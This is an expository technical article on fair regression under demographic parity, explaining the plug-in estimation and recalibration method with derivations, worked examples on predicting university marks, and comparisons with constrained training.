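# Fair regression by plug-in estimation and recalibration: methods, guarantees and comparison with constrained training

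## Fair regression and the demographic parity constraint

Fair regression predicts a number, such as a grade, a salary or a crime rate, while limiting how the predictions may differ between groups of people defined by a sensitive attribute such as gender or race. Ordinary regression has no such limit, so a model fitted to past records reproduces the differences between groups in those records, whatever their cause. Most early work on fair prediction dealt with yes/no classification, such as whether to grant a loan, and regression drew much less attention until about 2019.

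Our running example is a university that wants to predict new students' average marks at the end of the first semester, on a scale that ends at 30. It knows each student's school record, finances and gender. Chzhen, Denis and colleagues tested their method on data of this kind in *Fair Regression via Plug-In Estimator and Recalibration* (NeurIPS 2020). Their dataset covers 5,000 students who enrolled at the University of Genoa in 2017–2018, with 35 attributes each and gender as the sensitive attribute.

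Write X for a student's features, S for the group (coded −1 and 1), p_s for the share of group s in the population and Y for the mark. The regression function

η(x, s) = E[Y | X = x, S = s]

is the average mark of students in group s with features x. The squared risk of a predictor f is R(f) = E(Y − f(X, S))², its average squared error. No predictor has a lower squared risk than η, because for every f

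R(f) = R(η) + E(η(X, S) − f(X, S))².

The first term is the scatter of marks around their averages, and no choice of f can reduce it. The second term grows as f moves away from η, and it includes any increase in error caused by a fairness condition.

The condition in question is demographic parity, which the literature also calls statistical parity or independence. A predictor f satisfies it if, for every set C of real numbers (technically, every Borel set),

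P(f(X, S) ∈ C | S = −1) = P(f(X, S) ∈ C | S = 1).

Under demographic parity, the predicted marks of women and men have the same distribution, so a predicted mark gives no information about the student's gender. With more than two groups, the distribution must be the same in every group. A fair predictor always exists, because giving every student the same mark satisfies parity. The aim is to find f*, the predictor with the lowest squared risk among all those that satisfy parity.

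### Why the condition covers every set of values

In classification, parity means equal acceptance rates, which is one equation. In regression, equalising the shares above a single cut-off is usually not enough, because a predicted score rarely has only one use. Agarwal, Dudík and Wu (2019) point out in *Fair Regression* that practitioners often resist tools that give them a yes or no, because such tools limit their autonomy, and accept scores more readily. The people who receive the scores then set their own cut-offs.

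Suppose the model predicts a mark of 20 for half of the men and 26 for the other half, and 23 for half of the women and 30 for the rest. Demographic parity holds at a cut-off of 25, because half of each group is above it. But a scholarship for predicted marks over 28 would go to half of the women and no men, and a remedial course for those under 22 would take half of the men and no women. *Wasserstein Fair Classification* (2019) uses the term "strong demographic parity" for parity at all thresholds.

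Requiring exact parity at all thresholds is equivalent to requiring it on all sets. As Agarwal and colleagues note, the cumulative distribution function (the share of predictions at or below z, for each z) determines the whole distribution of a real number. If two such functions agree everywhere, the shares of predictions in every set also agree. The two requirements differ only when parity is approximate, as it always is for a model fitted to finite data.

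### Two distances: total variation and Kolmogorov–Smirnov

The total variation (TV) distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any set of values. When both distributions take finitely many values, it equals half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over those values. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance is the largest gap between the two cumulative distribution functions. It is the same maximum taken only over sets of the form "everything up to t", so it never exceeds the TV distance. *Fundamentals of Stein's method* (2011) lists this inequality among the basic relations between such metrics. Each distance is zero exactly when parity holds.

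An example shows how far apart they can be. Suppose the men's predictions are spread evenly over the hundred values 15.0, 15.1, …, 24.9, with one per cent of the men at each, and the women's are spread evenly over the same grid shifted up by 0.05, to 15.05, 15.15, …, 24.95.

- For KS, go up the scale. At 15.0 the men's function rises to 0.01 while the women's is still 0. At 15.05 the women's catches up, and the pattern repeats to the top. The gap is never more than 0.01, so KS = 0.01.
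- For TV, take C to be the men's hundred values. All of the men's predictions lie in C and none of the women's do, so TV = 1, the largest value possible.

With a finer grid, KS shrinks towards zero while TV stays at 1. If the women's predictions are instead two marks higher than the men's, at 17.0, 17.1, …, 26.9, only men have values from 15.0 to 16.9, and both distances equal 0.2. TV is therefore five times as large for a shift of a twentieth of a mark as for a shift of two marks, which is hard to defend if people will read the predictions and apply cut-offs. Chzhen and Schreuder (2020), in *A Minimax Framework for Quantifying Risk-Fairness Trade-Off in Regression*, call this extreme sensitivity to small changes the major drawback of TV as a measure of unfairness.

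The large TV distance in the half-step example reflects a real difference between the groups. The second decimal of the prediction is 0 for every man and 5 for every woman, so software that received the raw numbers could recover gender without error. A small KS distance rules out large disparities at any cut-off. It also rules them out in any single band of marks, because the share in a band is the difference of two values of the cumulative function and so can differ between groups by at most twice the KS distance. It gives no useful protection for a set made up of a hundred narrow bands, whereas a small TV distance rules out large disparities in any use of the predictions. Chzhen and colleagues prove their guarantees in TV but report KS in their experiments because TV takes a lot of computation.

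### The dispute over demographic parity

The definition of demographic parity does not involve the true outcome Y, and Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) object to it on that basis in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. If Y is correlated with the group, the perfect predictor f = Y violates parity, although in their view it "can hardly be considered discriminatory". Suppose the women at the university really do average 25 and the men 24. A model that predicted every mark correctly would violate parity, and the university would have to make its predictions less accurate to satisfy it. Charpentier, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints*, describe parity of the full distribution as often overly restrictive in regression, with a substantial loss of accuracy.

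Another criticism of parity is that it constrains only each group's distribution of predictions, so it would still hold if someone shuffled the men's predicted marks among the men at random. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, describe a malicious version, in which a firm selects unqualified members of a group and later cites their failure as grounds for excluding the group. Minimising squared risk discourages a deliberate shuffle, because shuffling raises the error. It helps less where the training data contain few members of a group, because the model then orders them badly without anyone intending it. Parity also conflicts with the idea that similar people should get similar predictions. *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024) illustrates this with predicted grades, where a correction that equalises the distributions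 for men and women may give different forecasts to students with similar test scores.

The case for parity starts from doubt about Y. The university's recorded marks may reflect how examiners treated a group as well as how well its members did. If so, a perfect predictor of those marks also reproduces the bias. *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) argues that accuracy measured against such labels is itself biased, so the familiar trade-off is partly between fairness and past unfairness. *How to be fair?* (2024) makes this argument precise by assuming that outcomes in an unbiased world would satisfy parity and that biased labelling then distorted them. Under these assumptions, a model that is accurate for the unbiased world also satisfies parity and the trade-off disappears, but this conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions.

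The evidence on whether parity repairs biased labels is mixed, and it comes from classification. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) found that decision thresholds under parity were robust when the recorded labels were wrong for one group, which makes sense because the constraint doesn't use the labels. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) examined the harder question of whether training on biased labels under a fairness constraint recovers the classifier that is best for the true labels. Under its model of labelling bias, equal opportunity (equal acceptance rates among people with a good outcome) did recover it, but demographic parity did not. Biased labels are therefore a reason to distrust accuracy scores, but they don't by themselves show that parity is the right remedy.

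Unequal outcomes can also be unjust even when they are recorded correctly. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, separate bias in measurement from what they call "life's bias", the circumstances that turn equal potential into unequal ability. Their example, from the philosopher Reuben Binns, is women with worse loan repayment records than men. Lenders may have been more lenient towards men, which is measurement bias, or women may more often be single parents and so find repayment harder, which is life's bias. Hertweck and colleagues use a counterexample to reject the rule that parity is right exactly when groups start with equal potential and either kind of bias, if unjust, drives them apart. Whether to enforce parity depends on its effects as well as on the injustice of the cause, and *A Systematic Approach to Group Fairness in Automated Decision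 Making* (2021) warns that enforcing it may harm the group it is meant to help. At the university, a student might lose a place on the remedial course because the correction raised their forecast.

Much of this depends on why the recorded gap exists, which can't be determined from the data alone. Hardt and colleagues proved that situations with different causal structures, which intuitively call for different verdicts, can produce identical joint statistics of outcome, group and prediction. Explaining the gap therefore requires knowledge about the examiners and the schools. Chzhen and colleagues caution that parity is one formalisation of fairness among others and may not reflect reality.

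### Ways to impose the constraint

Methods fall into three families according to where they intervene. Pre-processing changes the data, for example by learning a representation of the students that carries no information about gender, and then trains an ordinary model on the result. In-processing builds the constraint into training, as Agarwal and colleagues do by turning fair regression into a series of standard learning problems. Post-processing corrects a trained model's outputs without changing the model. It suits a university that already has a good model and can't easily retrain it, though it has to undo disparities introduced in training.

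These methods may or may not use the sensitive attribute at prediction time. A group-aware predictor has the form f(x, s), so two students with identical records but different genders may get different forecasts. A group-blind predictor has the form f(x) and must give them the same forecast. Hardt and colleagues use the term "fairness through unawareness" for the idea that omitting the attribute makes a predictor fair. This fails because other features encode the attribute. If school type and subject choice differ between women and men, a model without the gender column can still produce different distributions of forecasts for the two groups. The main method of Chzhen and colleagues is group-aware, but they also supply a modified version for settings, such as some legal ones, that don't permit group-aware predictors.

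Their method is a plug-in estimator: write the ideal predictor as a formula, then replace each unknown quantity in the formula by an estimate. The approach is an old one in classification, where the ideal rule without constraints is to accept whenever η(x, s), there the probability of a good outcome, is at least 1/2. Since everyone knows the threshold, estimating η is the whole job. A fairness constraint makes the threshold unknown. Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Labeled and Unlabeled Data for Consistent Fair Binary Classification*, worked this out for equal opportunity. They showed that the most accurate fair classifier accepts a member of group 1 when

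η(x, 1) · (2 − θ / P(Y = 1, S = 1)) ≥ 1

and a member of group −1 when

η(x, −1) · (2 + θ / P(Y = 1, S = −1)) ≥ 1,

with a single number θ that makes the two acceptance rates among good outcomes equal. At θ = 0 both thresholds are 1/2. With θ = 0.06 and probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, they become about 0.56 and 0.43.

Choosing θ requires no outcome data beyond those used to fit η̂. The acceptance rate among good outcomes in group s equals E[η(X, s)g(X, s) | S = s] / E[η(X, s) | S = s], where g is the classifier's 0-or-1 decision. This expression contains no Y, so one can fit η̂ on labelled examples and then choose θ on unlabelled ones (features and group membership, no outcome), which are usually easier to collect. As both samples grow, the unfairness provably goes to zero and the error goes to that of the best fair classifier. *Statistical Guarantees for Fairness Aware Plug-In Algorithms*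 (Khurana, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2021) traces an earlier, group-blind version of plug-in fair classification to Menon and Williamson in 2018, and supplies the proof of consistency that it had lacked.

The 2020 regression paper still fits on labelled data and corrects on unlabelled data, but it can't reuse the formula, because equal opportunity for a yes/no decision is one equation that a single number θ solves, whereas demographic parity for a predicted mark requires an equation for every set of values, and there are uncountably many such sets. Chzhen and colleagues therefore restrict the predictor to finitely many evenly spaced output values, which leaves one equation per value.

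## The most accurate fair predictor on a finite grid

The problem is to find

f* = arg min R(f) over all functions f(x, s) that satisfy demographic parity,

which imposes uncountably many equations, one for each set of values.

Chzhen and colleagues allow f to be any function, whereas earlier theory on fair regression limited it to a family such as linear models or trees. They assume only that outcomes lie in a known range, |Y| ≤ M. The university's marks run from 0 to 30, so subtracting 15 puts them between −15 and 15 and gives M = 15.

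The ideal predictor f* then stays in the same range. Clipping it would replace every prediction above M with M and every prediction below −M with −M. This applies the same function to both groups, so their prediction distributions remain equal. It also moves each out-of-range prediction closer to every possible outcome, so it can only reduce the squared risk.

### From every set of values to 2L+1 equations

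Choose a whole number L and allow only the 2L+1 equally spaced values q_ℓ = ℓM/L, for ℓ = −L, …, L. With M = 15 and L = 30 there are 61 values, half a mark apart. The problem becomes

g*_L = arg min R(g) over all functions g(x, s) with values on the grid such that, for every ℓ,
P(g(X, S) = q_ℓ | S = −1) = P(g(X, S) = q_ℓ | S = 1).

One of these equations is redundant, because the shares in each group add up to one.

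A predictor g that satisfies these constraints is fair in the full sense. For any set C, the probability that g falls in C is the sum of its probabilities at the grid values in C. These probabilities are the same in both groups, so the sums are too. The TV and KS distances between the two groups' distributions of g are therefore exactly zero.

Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan (2024), in *Regression under demographic parity constraints via unlabeled post-processing*, credit the idea of a grid, which predates the formula below, to Agarwal and colleagues, who used one to train models under the constraint. A referee noted in the published NeurIPS reviews of *Fair regression via plug-in estimator and recalibration with statistical guarantees* (2020) that some applications expect continuous predictions, which a grid does not provide. This matters little for marks that a university would round to the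 nearest half anyway.

### What the grid costs in accuracy

Restricting the outputs to the grid can only increase the risk. To prove that the increase is small, we round the ideal predictor f* down to T(f*), the largest grid value not above f*, and check two things about the result.

First, T(f*) is fair. It equals q_ℓ exactly when f* is at least q_ℓ and below the next grid value or, for the top grid value, when f* = M. Since f* has the same distribution in both groups, each of these events has the same probability in both groups. So T(f*) satisfies all the grid equations. Since g*_L has the lowest risk among predictors that satisfy them, its risk is at most R(T(f*)).

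Second, T(f*) has a risk close to that of f*. Expanding the square gives

R(T(f*)) = R(f*) + E(f* − T(f*))² + 2E[(Y − f*)(f* − T(f*))].

Rounding down moves a prediction by at most M/L, so the middle term is at most M²/L². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the last term is at most 2√R(f*) · M/L. Finally, R(f*) is at most σ², the variance of Y, because the constant prediction E[Y] is fair and has risk σ². Together these steps give the bound of Chzhen and colleagues:

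R(g*_L) ≤ R(f*) + 2σM/L + M²/L².

The bound goes to zero as L grows, which is all Chzhen and colleagues' later argument requires, but it is loose. If σ is 3 marks, M = 15 and L = 30, the bound is 3 + 0.25 = 3.25 squared marks. The models they fitted to the Genoa data had total mean squared errors between 1.3 and 2.6, so a half-mark grid would be useless if it actually added 3.25 to the error.

Almost all of the 3.25 comes from the last term of the expansion, but that term is zero. Any function of a fair predictor is also fair, because it transforms two equal distributions in the same way. One such function is E[Y | f*], the average outcome among people who receive a given prediction. Its risk is that of f* minus E(f* − E[Y | f*])². No fair predictor has a lower risk than f*, so the subtracted term is zero and f* = E[Y | f*]. The errors Y − f* therefore average zero at every value of f*. The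 rounding error f* − T(f*) depends only on f*, so its product with Y − f* also averages zero.

The remaining term is M²/L². Rounding to the nearest grid value instead of down is equally fair and reduces this term to M²/(4L²). For the university, this is 0.0625 squared marks instead of 3.25. Charpentier and colleagues use a similar rounding argument for their localized constraints, and their bound is also of order M²/L.

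### Deriving the formula

Since R(g) = R(η) + E(η − g)², minimising the risk means minimising the average squared distance from η. To handle the constraints, attach a multiplier λ_ℓ to each grid equation and add the result to the objective:

𝓛(g, λ) = E(η(X, S) − g(X, S))² + Σ_ℓ λ_ℓ [P(g = q_ℓ | S = −1) − P(g = q_ℓ | S = 1)].

If g is fair, every bracket is zero, so 𝓛 equals the squared distance for any λ. If g is unfair, some bracket is nonzero, and its multiplier can be chosen to make 𝓛 arbitrarily large. The constrained problem is therefore the same as finding the g that minimises the maximum of 𝓛 over λ.

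The next step is to regroup the terms. Each person receives exactly one grid value, so 𝓛 is a sum of costs over people. Giving the value q_ℓ to someone in group s with features x costs

−sλ_ℓ + p_s(η(x, s) − ℓM/L)²,

and 𝓛 is the average of this cost within group −1 plus its average within group 1. The share p_s appears because the squared error averages over the whole population, while the constraint compares averages within groups.

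Now exchange the order, and minimise over g first with λ held fixed. Once λ is fixed, no constraint links one person's prediction to another's. The best g therefore gives each person the cheapest grid value:

g_λ(x, s) = ℓM/L, where ℓ minimises −sλ_ℓ + p_s(η(x, s) − ℓM/L)².

With all multipliers at zero, this is ordinary rounding of η. A positive λ_ℓ lowers the objective for predicting q_ℓ in group 1 and raises it by the same amount in group −1.

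It remains to choose λ. Substituting g_λ into 𝓛 and reversing the sign turns the outer maximisation into the problem of minimising

H(λ) = Σ_s E[ max_ℓ { sλ_ℓ − p_s(η(X, s) − ℓM/L)² } | S = s ].

This function is convex because, for each person, every expression in the braces is a straight-line function of λ, the maximum of such functions is convex, and averaging preserves convexity.

H also has a minimum. Adding the same constant to every λ_ℓ doesn't change H, because the effects on the two groups cancel, so one can set the smallest multiplier to zero. Squared distances on [−M, M] are at most 4M², so H(λ) ≥ max λ_ℓ − min λ_ℓ − 4M². Since H(0) ≤ 0, multipliers that differ by more than 4M² can't be optimal, and the search can be limited to values between 0 and 4M².

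The slope of H connects this minimisation to fairness. A small increase in λ_ℓ affects the maximum only for people whose cheapest value is q_ℓ. It raises the maximum at rate 1 in group 1 and lowers it at rate 1 in group −1. Hence

∂H/∂λ_ℓ = P(g_λ = q_ℓ | S = 1) − P(g_λ = q_ℓ | S = −1).

At a minimum every slope is zero, and these 2L+1 conditions are the parity equations. Elsewhere, the slopes give the direction to move. If group 1 receives q_ℓ more often than group −1, the slope is positive, and lowering λ_ℓ makes the predictor less likely to choose q_ℓ for group 1 and more likely to choose it for group −1.

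The derivation isn't finished, because exchanging a minimum and a maximum can change the answer. General theorems that permit the exchange rely on convexity, and the set of functions with values on a grid isn't convex. The NeurIPS referee asked whether the exchange was really as obvious as the paper's proof implied. A direct argument avoids the difficulty. Let λ* be a minimiser of H, so that g_λ* is fair, and let g be any other fair predictor on the grid. Then

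E(η − g)² = 𝓛(g, λ*) ≥ 𝓛(g_λ*, λ*) = E(η − g_λ*)².

The two equalities hold because both predictors are fair, so their brackets vanish. The inequality holds because g_λ* minimises 𝓛 at λ*. No fair predictor on the grid is closer to η, which proves the main result of Chzhen and colleagues:

g*_L(x, s) = ℓM/L, where ℓ minimises −sλ*_ℓ + p_s(η(x, s) − ℓM/L)².

Charpentier and colleagues prove their own formula this way and extend the result to any number of groups. Each group then has its own multipliers, which must sum to zero across the groups. With two groups, the multipliers are λ for one and −λ for the other, as above.

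The formula requires η, the shares p_s and the distribution of X in each group. These are unknown in practice, so the plug-in method replaces them with estimates. Only the estimate of η requires outcomes, so once it is available, unlabelled data are enough to compute the multipliers.

### How the correction moves predictions

Comparing two grid values shows what the formula does to η. Take q_k < q_ℓ. In the difference between their costs the term in η² cancels, so the difference is a straight line in η. For someone in group s, the higher value is cheaper when

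η > (q_k + q_ℓ)/2 − s(λ_ℓ − λ_k) / (2p_s(q_ℓ − q_k)).

The first term is the midpoint, where ordinary rounding would switch from one value to the other. The multipliers move this cut point in opposite directions for the two groups. The predictor therefore assigns each grid value to an interval of η within each group. A student with a higher η never gets a lower prediction than another student in the same group, though the correction can create ties.

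The most accurate fair predictor makes most of the adjustment in the smaller group, because moving a small group adds less to the total squared error. Since p_s is in the denominator, the same multipliers move the smaller group's cut points further. If women are 20 per cent of the students and men 80 per cent, the women's cut points move four times as far as the men's.

### Where continuity matters

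The formula for the slope of H assumes that each person has a single best value. Where two values tie, the maximum has a kink and no slope. The comparison above shows that any two values tie at only one point of η. Chzhen and colleagues therefore assume that, in each group, the share of people with η(X, s) ≤ t is a continuous function of t. No single value of η then has positive probability, so ties have probability zero and H has a slope everywhere. The grid reduction, the accuracy it loses and the existence of a minimiser don't depend on this assumption.

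A small example shows what goes wrong without it. Suppose the groups are the same size, M = 1 and L = 4, so the grid values are 0.25 apart. Everyone in group 1 has the same features and η = 0. In group −1, η is −0.5 for half of the people and 0.5 for the other half.

The members of group 1 are identical, so a deterministic predictor must give them all the same value, and parity then requires that value for everyone. The best choice is 0, at an average squared distance of 0.125 from η. A randomized predictor can satisfy parity at a distance of 0.0625 by giving each member of group 1 either −0.25 or 0.25 with equal probability and moving group −1 from ±0.5 to ±0.25. At the optimal multipliers, −0.25 and 0.25 are exactly tied for group 1, and the formula cannot split the group between them.

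When η varies continuously, people in the same group differ slightly in η, and the predictor can use these differences to split them among the grid values without randomizing. The referee pointed out that this is an advantage over the method of Agarwal and colleagues, which produces a probability distribution over several models.

The continuity assumption fails if the only features are a few categories, such as school type and region. It also fails for fitted decision trees, which give many people identical outputs. Charpentier and colleagues break ties by adding a tiny uniform random number to each output of the fitted model. The 2024 paper by Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan, which deals with predictors that are not allowed to use the group, allows random predictions from the start. A predictor then assigns each person a probability for every grid value, and both the risk and the constraints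 are linear in those probabilities. This restores convexity, so Sion's minimax theorem justifies exchanging the minimum and maximum without any continuity assumption.

The method also adds a small penalty that favours spreading the probability over several values. The solution gives each value a probability proportional to exp(−β × cost), where a larger β means a weaker penalty. The penalty raises the risk by at most log(2L+1)/β, which is about 0.04 for 61 grid values and β = 100.

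### Two uniform groups, worked in full

Suppose the two groups are of equal size, η is uniform on [−1, 0] in group −1 and uniform on [0, 1] in group 1, and M = 1. The distributions of η don't overlap, so without a correction the TV and KS distances are both 1, their largest possible value. With L = 2, the grid is −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1.

To find the multipliers, start with the gap D between those of −0.5 and 0, and suppose that nobody receives −1. By the cut-point formula, members of group 1 receive −0.5 when η is below 2D − 0.25, which is also their share, since η is uniform on [0, 1]. Members of group −1 receive it when η is below −2D − 0.25, a share of 0.75 − 2D. Parity requires 2D − 0.25 = 0.75 − 2D, so D = 0.25. By symmetry the gap between the multipliers of 0 and 0.5 is also 0.25. Setting the middle multiplier to zero and continuing the same steps outwards gives

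λ = 0.5, 0.25, 0, −0.25, −0.5,

or λ_ℓ = −q_ℓ/2.

With these multipliers, giving the value q to someone in group 1 costs q/2 + ½(η − q)². Completing the square turns this into ½(q − (η − 0.5))² plus terms without q. So the cheapest value for group 1 is the grid value nearest to η − 0.5. For group −1 the sign of the multiplier changes, and the cheapest value is the one nearest to η + 0.5. The formula shifts each group by 0.5 towards the other and then rounds. The costs for one person from each group are:

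| Grid value | λ | Group 1, η = 0.6 | Group −1, η = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 0.780 | 0.680 |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.355 | 0.255 |
| 0 | 0 | **0.180** | **0.080** |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.255 | 0.155 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.580 | 0.480 |

Both people receive 0, although their expected outcomes differ by a whole unit. Ordinary rounding would have given them 0.5 and −0.5.

After the shift, both groups are uniform on [−0.5, 0.5]. In each group, rounding gives −0.5 to the quarter below −0.25, 0 to the half between −0.25 and 0.25, and 0.5 to the quarter above 0.25. Nobody receives −1 or 1, so each of the five values has the same share in both groups. All five slopes of H are therefore zero, and the multipliers are optimal. The multipliers for −1 and 1 aren't unique. With the other four held fixed, neither group uses −1 for any λ between 0.375 and 0.625, and neither uses 1 for any λ between −0.625 and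 −0.375.

The average squared distance from η has two parts. The first is the price of parity, and no fair predictor can avoid it, on a grid or off it. A fair predictor has the same mean m in both groups, while η has means of −0.5 and 0.5. The average squared distance within a group is at least the squared difference of the means, so the total is at least

½(−0.5 − m)² + ½(0.5 − m)² = 0.25 + m² ≥ 0.25.

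The shift by 0.5 reaches this minimum exactly. For general distributions, the solution without a grid matches ranks between the groups, which here gives the same shift.

The second part is the error added by rounding. The rounding errors are uniform between −0.25 and 0.25, so their average square is 0.5²/12 = 1/48, or about 0.021. The total is 0.25 + 1/48, or about 0.271. The value of −H at these multipliers is the same, so no fair predictor on this grid does better.

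The general bound is far larger than the 0.021 that the grid actually adds to the error. The variance of η over the whole population is 1/3, and the variance of Y can't be smaller, so σ is at least 0.577. The bound 2σM/L + M²/L² is then at least 0.577 + 0.25 = 0.827, about forty times the actual increase. The sharper bound M²/(4L²) gives 0.0625, three times the actual increase, because it is computed as if every rounding error were the largest possible.

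As the grid gets finer, the general bound becomes looser relative to the actual increase in error, because the bound falls in proportion to 1/L and the actual increase in proportion to 1/L². At L = 20 the actual increase is 1/4800, or about 0.0002, while the bound is still at least 0.06. The 0.25 for parity does not depend on L.

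## Recalibrating a fitted model with unlabelled data

The grid formula has three unknowns: the regression function η, the group shares p_s and the multipliers λ*. Chzhen and colleagues estimate η from n labelled examples, and p_s and λ* from N unlabelled ones. At the university, the labelled examples could be last year's students, who already have marks. The unlabelled ones could be this year's intake, for whom the university has school records and gender but no marks yet.

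### The procedure step by step

1. Fit a regression model η̂ to the n labelled examples. If it produces values outside [−M, M], replace them with the nearest end of that range.
2. Apply η̂ to each of the N unlabelled people, and estimate the group shares by p̂_s = N_s/N.
3. Find the multipliers λ̂ that minimise
Ĥ(λ) = Σ_s (1/N_s) Σ_{i in group s} max_ℓ { sλ_ℓ − p̂_s(η̂(X_i, s) − ℓM/L)² }.
4. For a new person in group s with features x, predict
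ĝ(x, s) = ℓM/L, where ℓ minimises −sλ̂_ℓ + p̂_s(η̂(x, s) − ℓM/L)².
If several values of ℓ tie, take the smallest.

Ĥ is the function H from the derivation of the formula, with averages over the unlabelled sample in place of expectations. Wherever nobody is tied between two grid values, its slopes are again the differences between the groups in the share of people assigned each grid value, now computed from that sample.

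Step 1 can use any regression method, from ridge regression to random forests, and a university that already has a model can skip this step. The unlabelled data show the distribution of the model's outputs in each group, which is all that demographic parity depends on. The data must therefore come from people similar to those who will receive predictions. If next year's intake has a different mix of schools, multipliers computed on this year's intake will equalise the wrong distributions.

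To make predictions, the university must keep the fitted model, the estimated group shares and the 2L+1 multipliers (61 for a half-mark grid). It can delete the unlabelled records. It could also replace the multipliers with at most 2L cut points per group, because each grid value corresponds to one interval of η̂.

### Finding the multipliers

Ĥ is convex, so every local minimum is global, but it has a kink wherever a person's optimal grid value changes. Subgradient descent handles kinks by using the slope on one side of them, and Charpentier and colleagues use it for their localized constraints. It needs on the order of 1/ε² steps to bring the objective within ε of its minimum. Chzhen and colleagues reduce this to the order of 1/ε with Yurii Nesterov's technique of replacing the kinked function with a smooth approximation.

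For any numbers a_−L, …, a_L, they replace the maximum with

β log( (1/(2L+1)) Σ_ℓ exp(a_ℓ/β) ),

a log-sum-exp with temperature β > 0. It is never above the maximum and at most β log(2L+1) below it. Adding up the two groups, the smoothed objective Ĥ_β is at most 2β log(2L+1) below Ĥ, which is 0.06 for β = 0.01 and 21 grid values. (This β is the inverse of the one in the 2024 method with random predictions, where a larger β meant less smoothing.)

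In the smoothed problem a person no longer has a single cheapest value. Each grid value gets a weight

w_ℓ = exp(a_ℓ/β) / Σ_j exp(a_j/β), with a_ℓ = sλ_ℓ − p̂_s(η̂(x, s) − q_ℓ)²,

and most of the weight goes to the cheapest value or is split between two that are nearly tied. The slope of Ĥ_β in λ_ℓ is the average of w_ℓ in group 1 minus its average in group −1. If λ moves by a distance d, the vector of slopes changes by at most 2d/β, which makes β/2 a safe step size. Accelerated gradient descent starts from λ_1 = z_1 = 0 and repeats

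z_{t+1} = λ_t − (β/2) ∇Ĥ_β(λ_t),
λ_{t+1} = z_{t+1} + c_t(z_{t+1} − z_t).

The second line adds momentum by continuing a little in the direction of the last move. The factor c_t = (τ_t − 1)/τ_{t+1} rises from 0 towards 1, where τ_0 = 0 and τ_t = (1 + √(1 + 4τ²_{t−1}))/2.

In the example of two uniform groups, the predictor only rounds at λ = 0, so half of group 1 and nobody in group −1 receives 0.5. The slope there is 0.5. With β = 0.01, the first step lowers the multiplier for 0.5 by 0.0025, and its final value is −0.25. Plain gradient descent would need a hundred steps or more to reach that value, which is why momentum is useful.

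Chzhen and colleagues prove that the objective ends within ε of its minimum after

T = 256M²√(2L+1) · log(2L+1) / ε

steps, if β = M²√(2L+1) / (T log(2L+1)). For M = 1, L = 10 and ε = 0.1, this is 2,560 × 4.58 × 3.04, or about 36,000 steps, with β around 0.00004. They remark that they did not try to improve the constant 256, because they cared about how T depends on N and ε.

It can be improved a lot. An earlier line of their proof bounds the error after T steps by

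4‖λ̂_β‖²/(βT²) + 2β log(2L+1),

where λ̂_β minimises the smoothed objective and has length at most √(2L+1) · (4M² + 2β log(2L+1)). In the numeric case, β = 0.008 brings this below 0.1 after about 1,850 steps, a twentieth of the number in the theorem. Either run is short. Each step computes 2L+1 weights for N people, so with 5,000 people the 36,000 steps take some 3.8 billion exponentials, a matter of minutes on an ordinary computer.

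The choice of ε matters more. At λ = 0, H equals minus the squared error of plain rounding, and at its minimum it equals minus the squared error of the best fair predictor on the grid. The total decrease in H is therefore the squared error that parity adds. In the two-group example this is 0.25, so with ε = 0.1 the search could stop with 40 per cent of the decrease still to go. Chzhen and colleagues suggest an ε of order N^(−1/4), which makes the number of steps grow like N^(3/8) log N.

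They tried β = 0.1 and β = 0.01 in their experiments, hundreds of times larger than the theorem's value for the numeric case, and left the effect of β on accuracy and fairness to future work. Anyone reusing these values should first check the scale of the outcome, because the weights compare β with squared distances. For example, a β of 0.01 for grades rescaled to 0–1 corresponds to a β of 9 for marks out of 30.

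### How fine a grid

A finer grid reduces rounding error but leaves more multipliers to estimate from the same N people. Chzhen and colleagues balance the two terms in their error bound by setting L = N^(1/4). They tried L = 6, 12 and 24 because all their datasets had fewer than 24⁴ (about 330,000) records. Charpentier and colleagues make a similar trade-off with N^(1/3) grid values. For the university's 5,000 students, both rules give about 17 values.

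The table shows what the three values of L mean for marks out of 30. The last column assumes that rounding errors are spread evenly over a grid step.

| L | N at which N^(1/4) = L | Step between grid values, in marks | Squared error added by rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1,296 | 2.5 | 0.52 |
| 12 | 20,736 | 1.25 | 0.13 |
| 24 | 331,776 | 0.625 | 0.03 |

With 5,000 students the rule gives L = 8, a step of almost two marks and an added error of about 0.29. The random forest that Chzhen and colleagues fitted to the Genoa data had a mean squared error of 1.31 before any correction, so 0.29 would be a noticeable loss. The rule gives the rate at which L should grow with N but not the constant, so it is better to tune L. Chzhen and colleagues tuned it by ten-fold cross-validation, shortlisting every setting whose mean squared error was within 10 per cent of the best and then choosing the one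 with the smallest KS distance.

A coarse grid also makes the discrete outputs a practical problem. On a two-mark grid, dozens of students share each predicted mark. Students with nearly equal η̂ on either side of a cut point get predictions two marks apart, while students almost two marks apart may get the same prediction. If a scholarship goes to the top hundred, the university has to break ties, and using η̂ to do so would bring back some of the disparity, because among students who share a predicted mark, η̂ still differs between women and men.

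### One sample or two

The procedure uses separate samples because a model's outputs on its training data do not reliably indicate its outputs on new people. A random forest, for example, fits last year's students more closely than it will predict next year's, so its fitted values are more spread out than its predictions. Multipliers that equalise the groups' fitted values may therefore not equalise their predictions. The proofs also require separate samples, since they treat η̂ as a function fixed before the unlabelled data are drawn. Chzhen and colleagues call it an important open problem whether one dataset could serve both purposes with the same guarantees.

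In their main comparison with other methods, they used the same sample for fitting and recalibration anyway. They tested the effect of adding unlabelled data on a law school dataset of 20,649 students, predicting grades with race as the sensitive attribute. They fitted a random forest to a tenth of the data and recalibrated it on the same tenth, then repeated this with an extra one to eight tenths of the data, unlabelled. The mean squared error fell from 0.096 to 0.093 with one extra tenth and to 0.089 with eight, while their measure of disparity fell from 0.046 to 0.044 and then to 0.038. The gains are steady but small, given that the disparity varied by about 0.005 between the 30 repetitions. Most of the gain came from the size of the unlabelled sample, which suggests that reusing the training data did little harm here.

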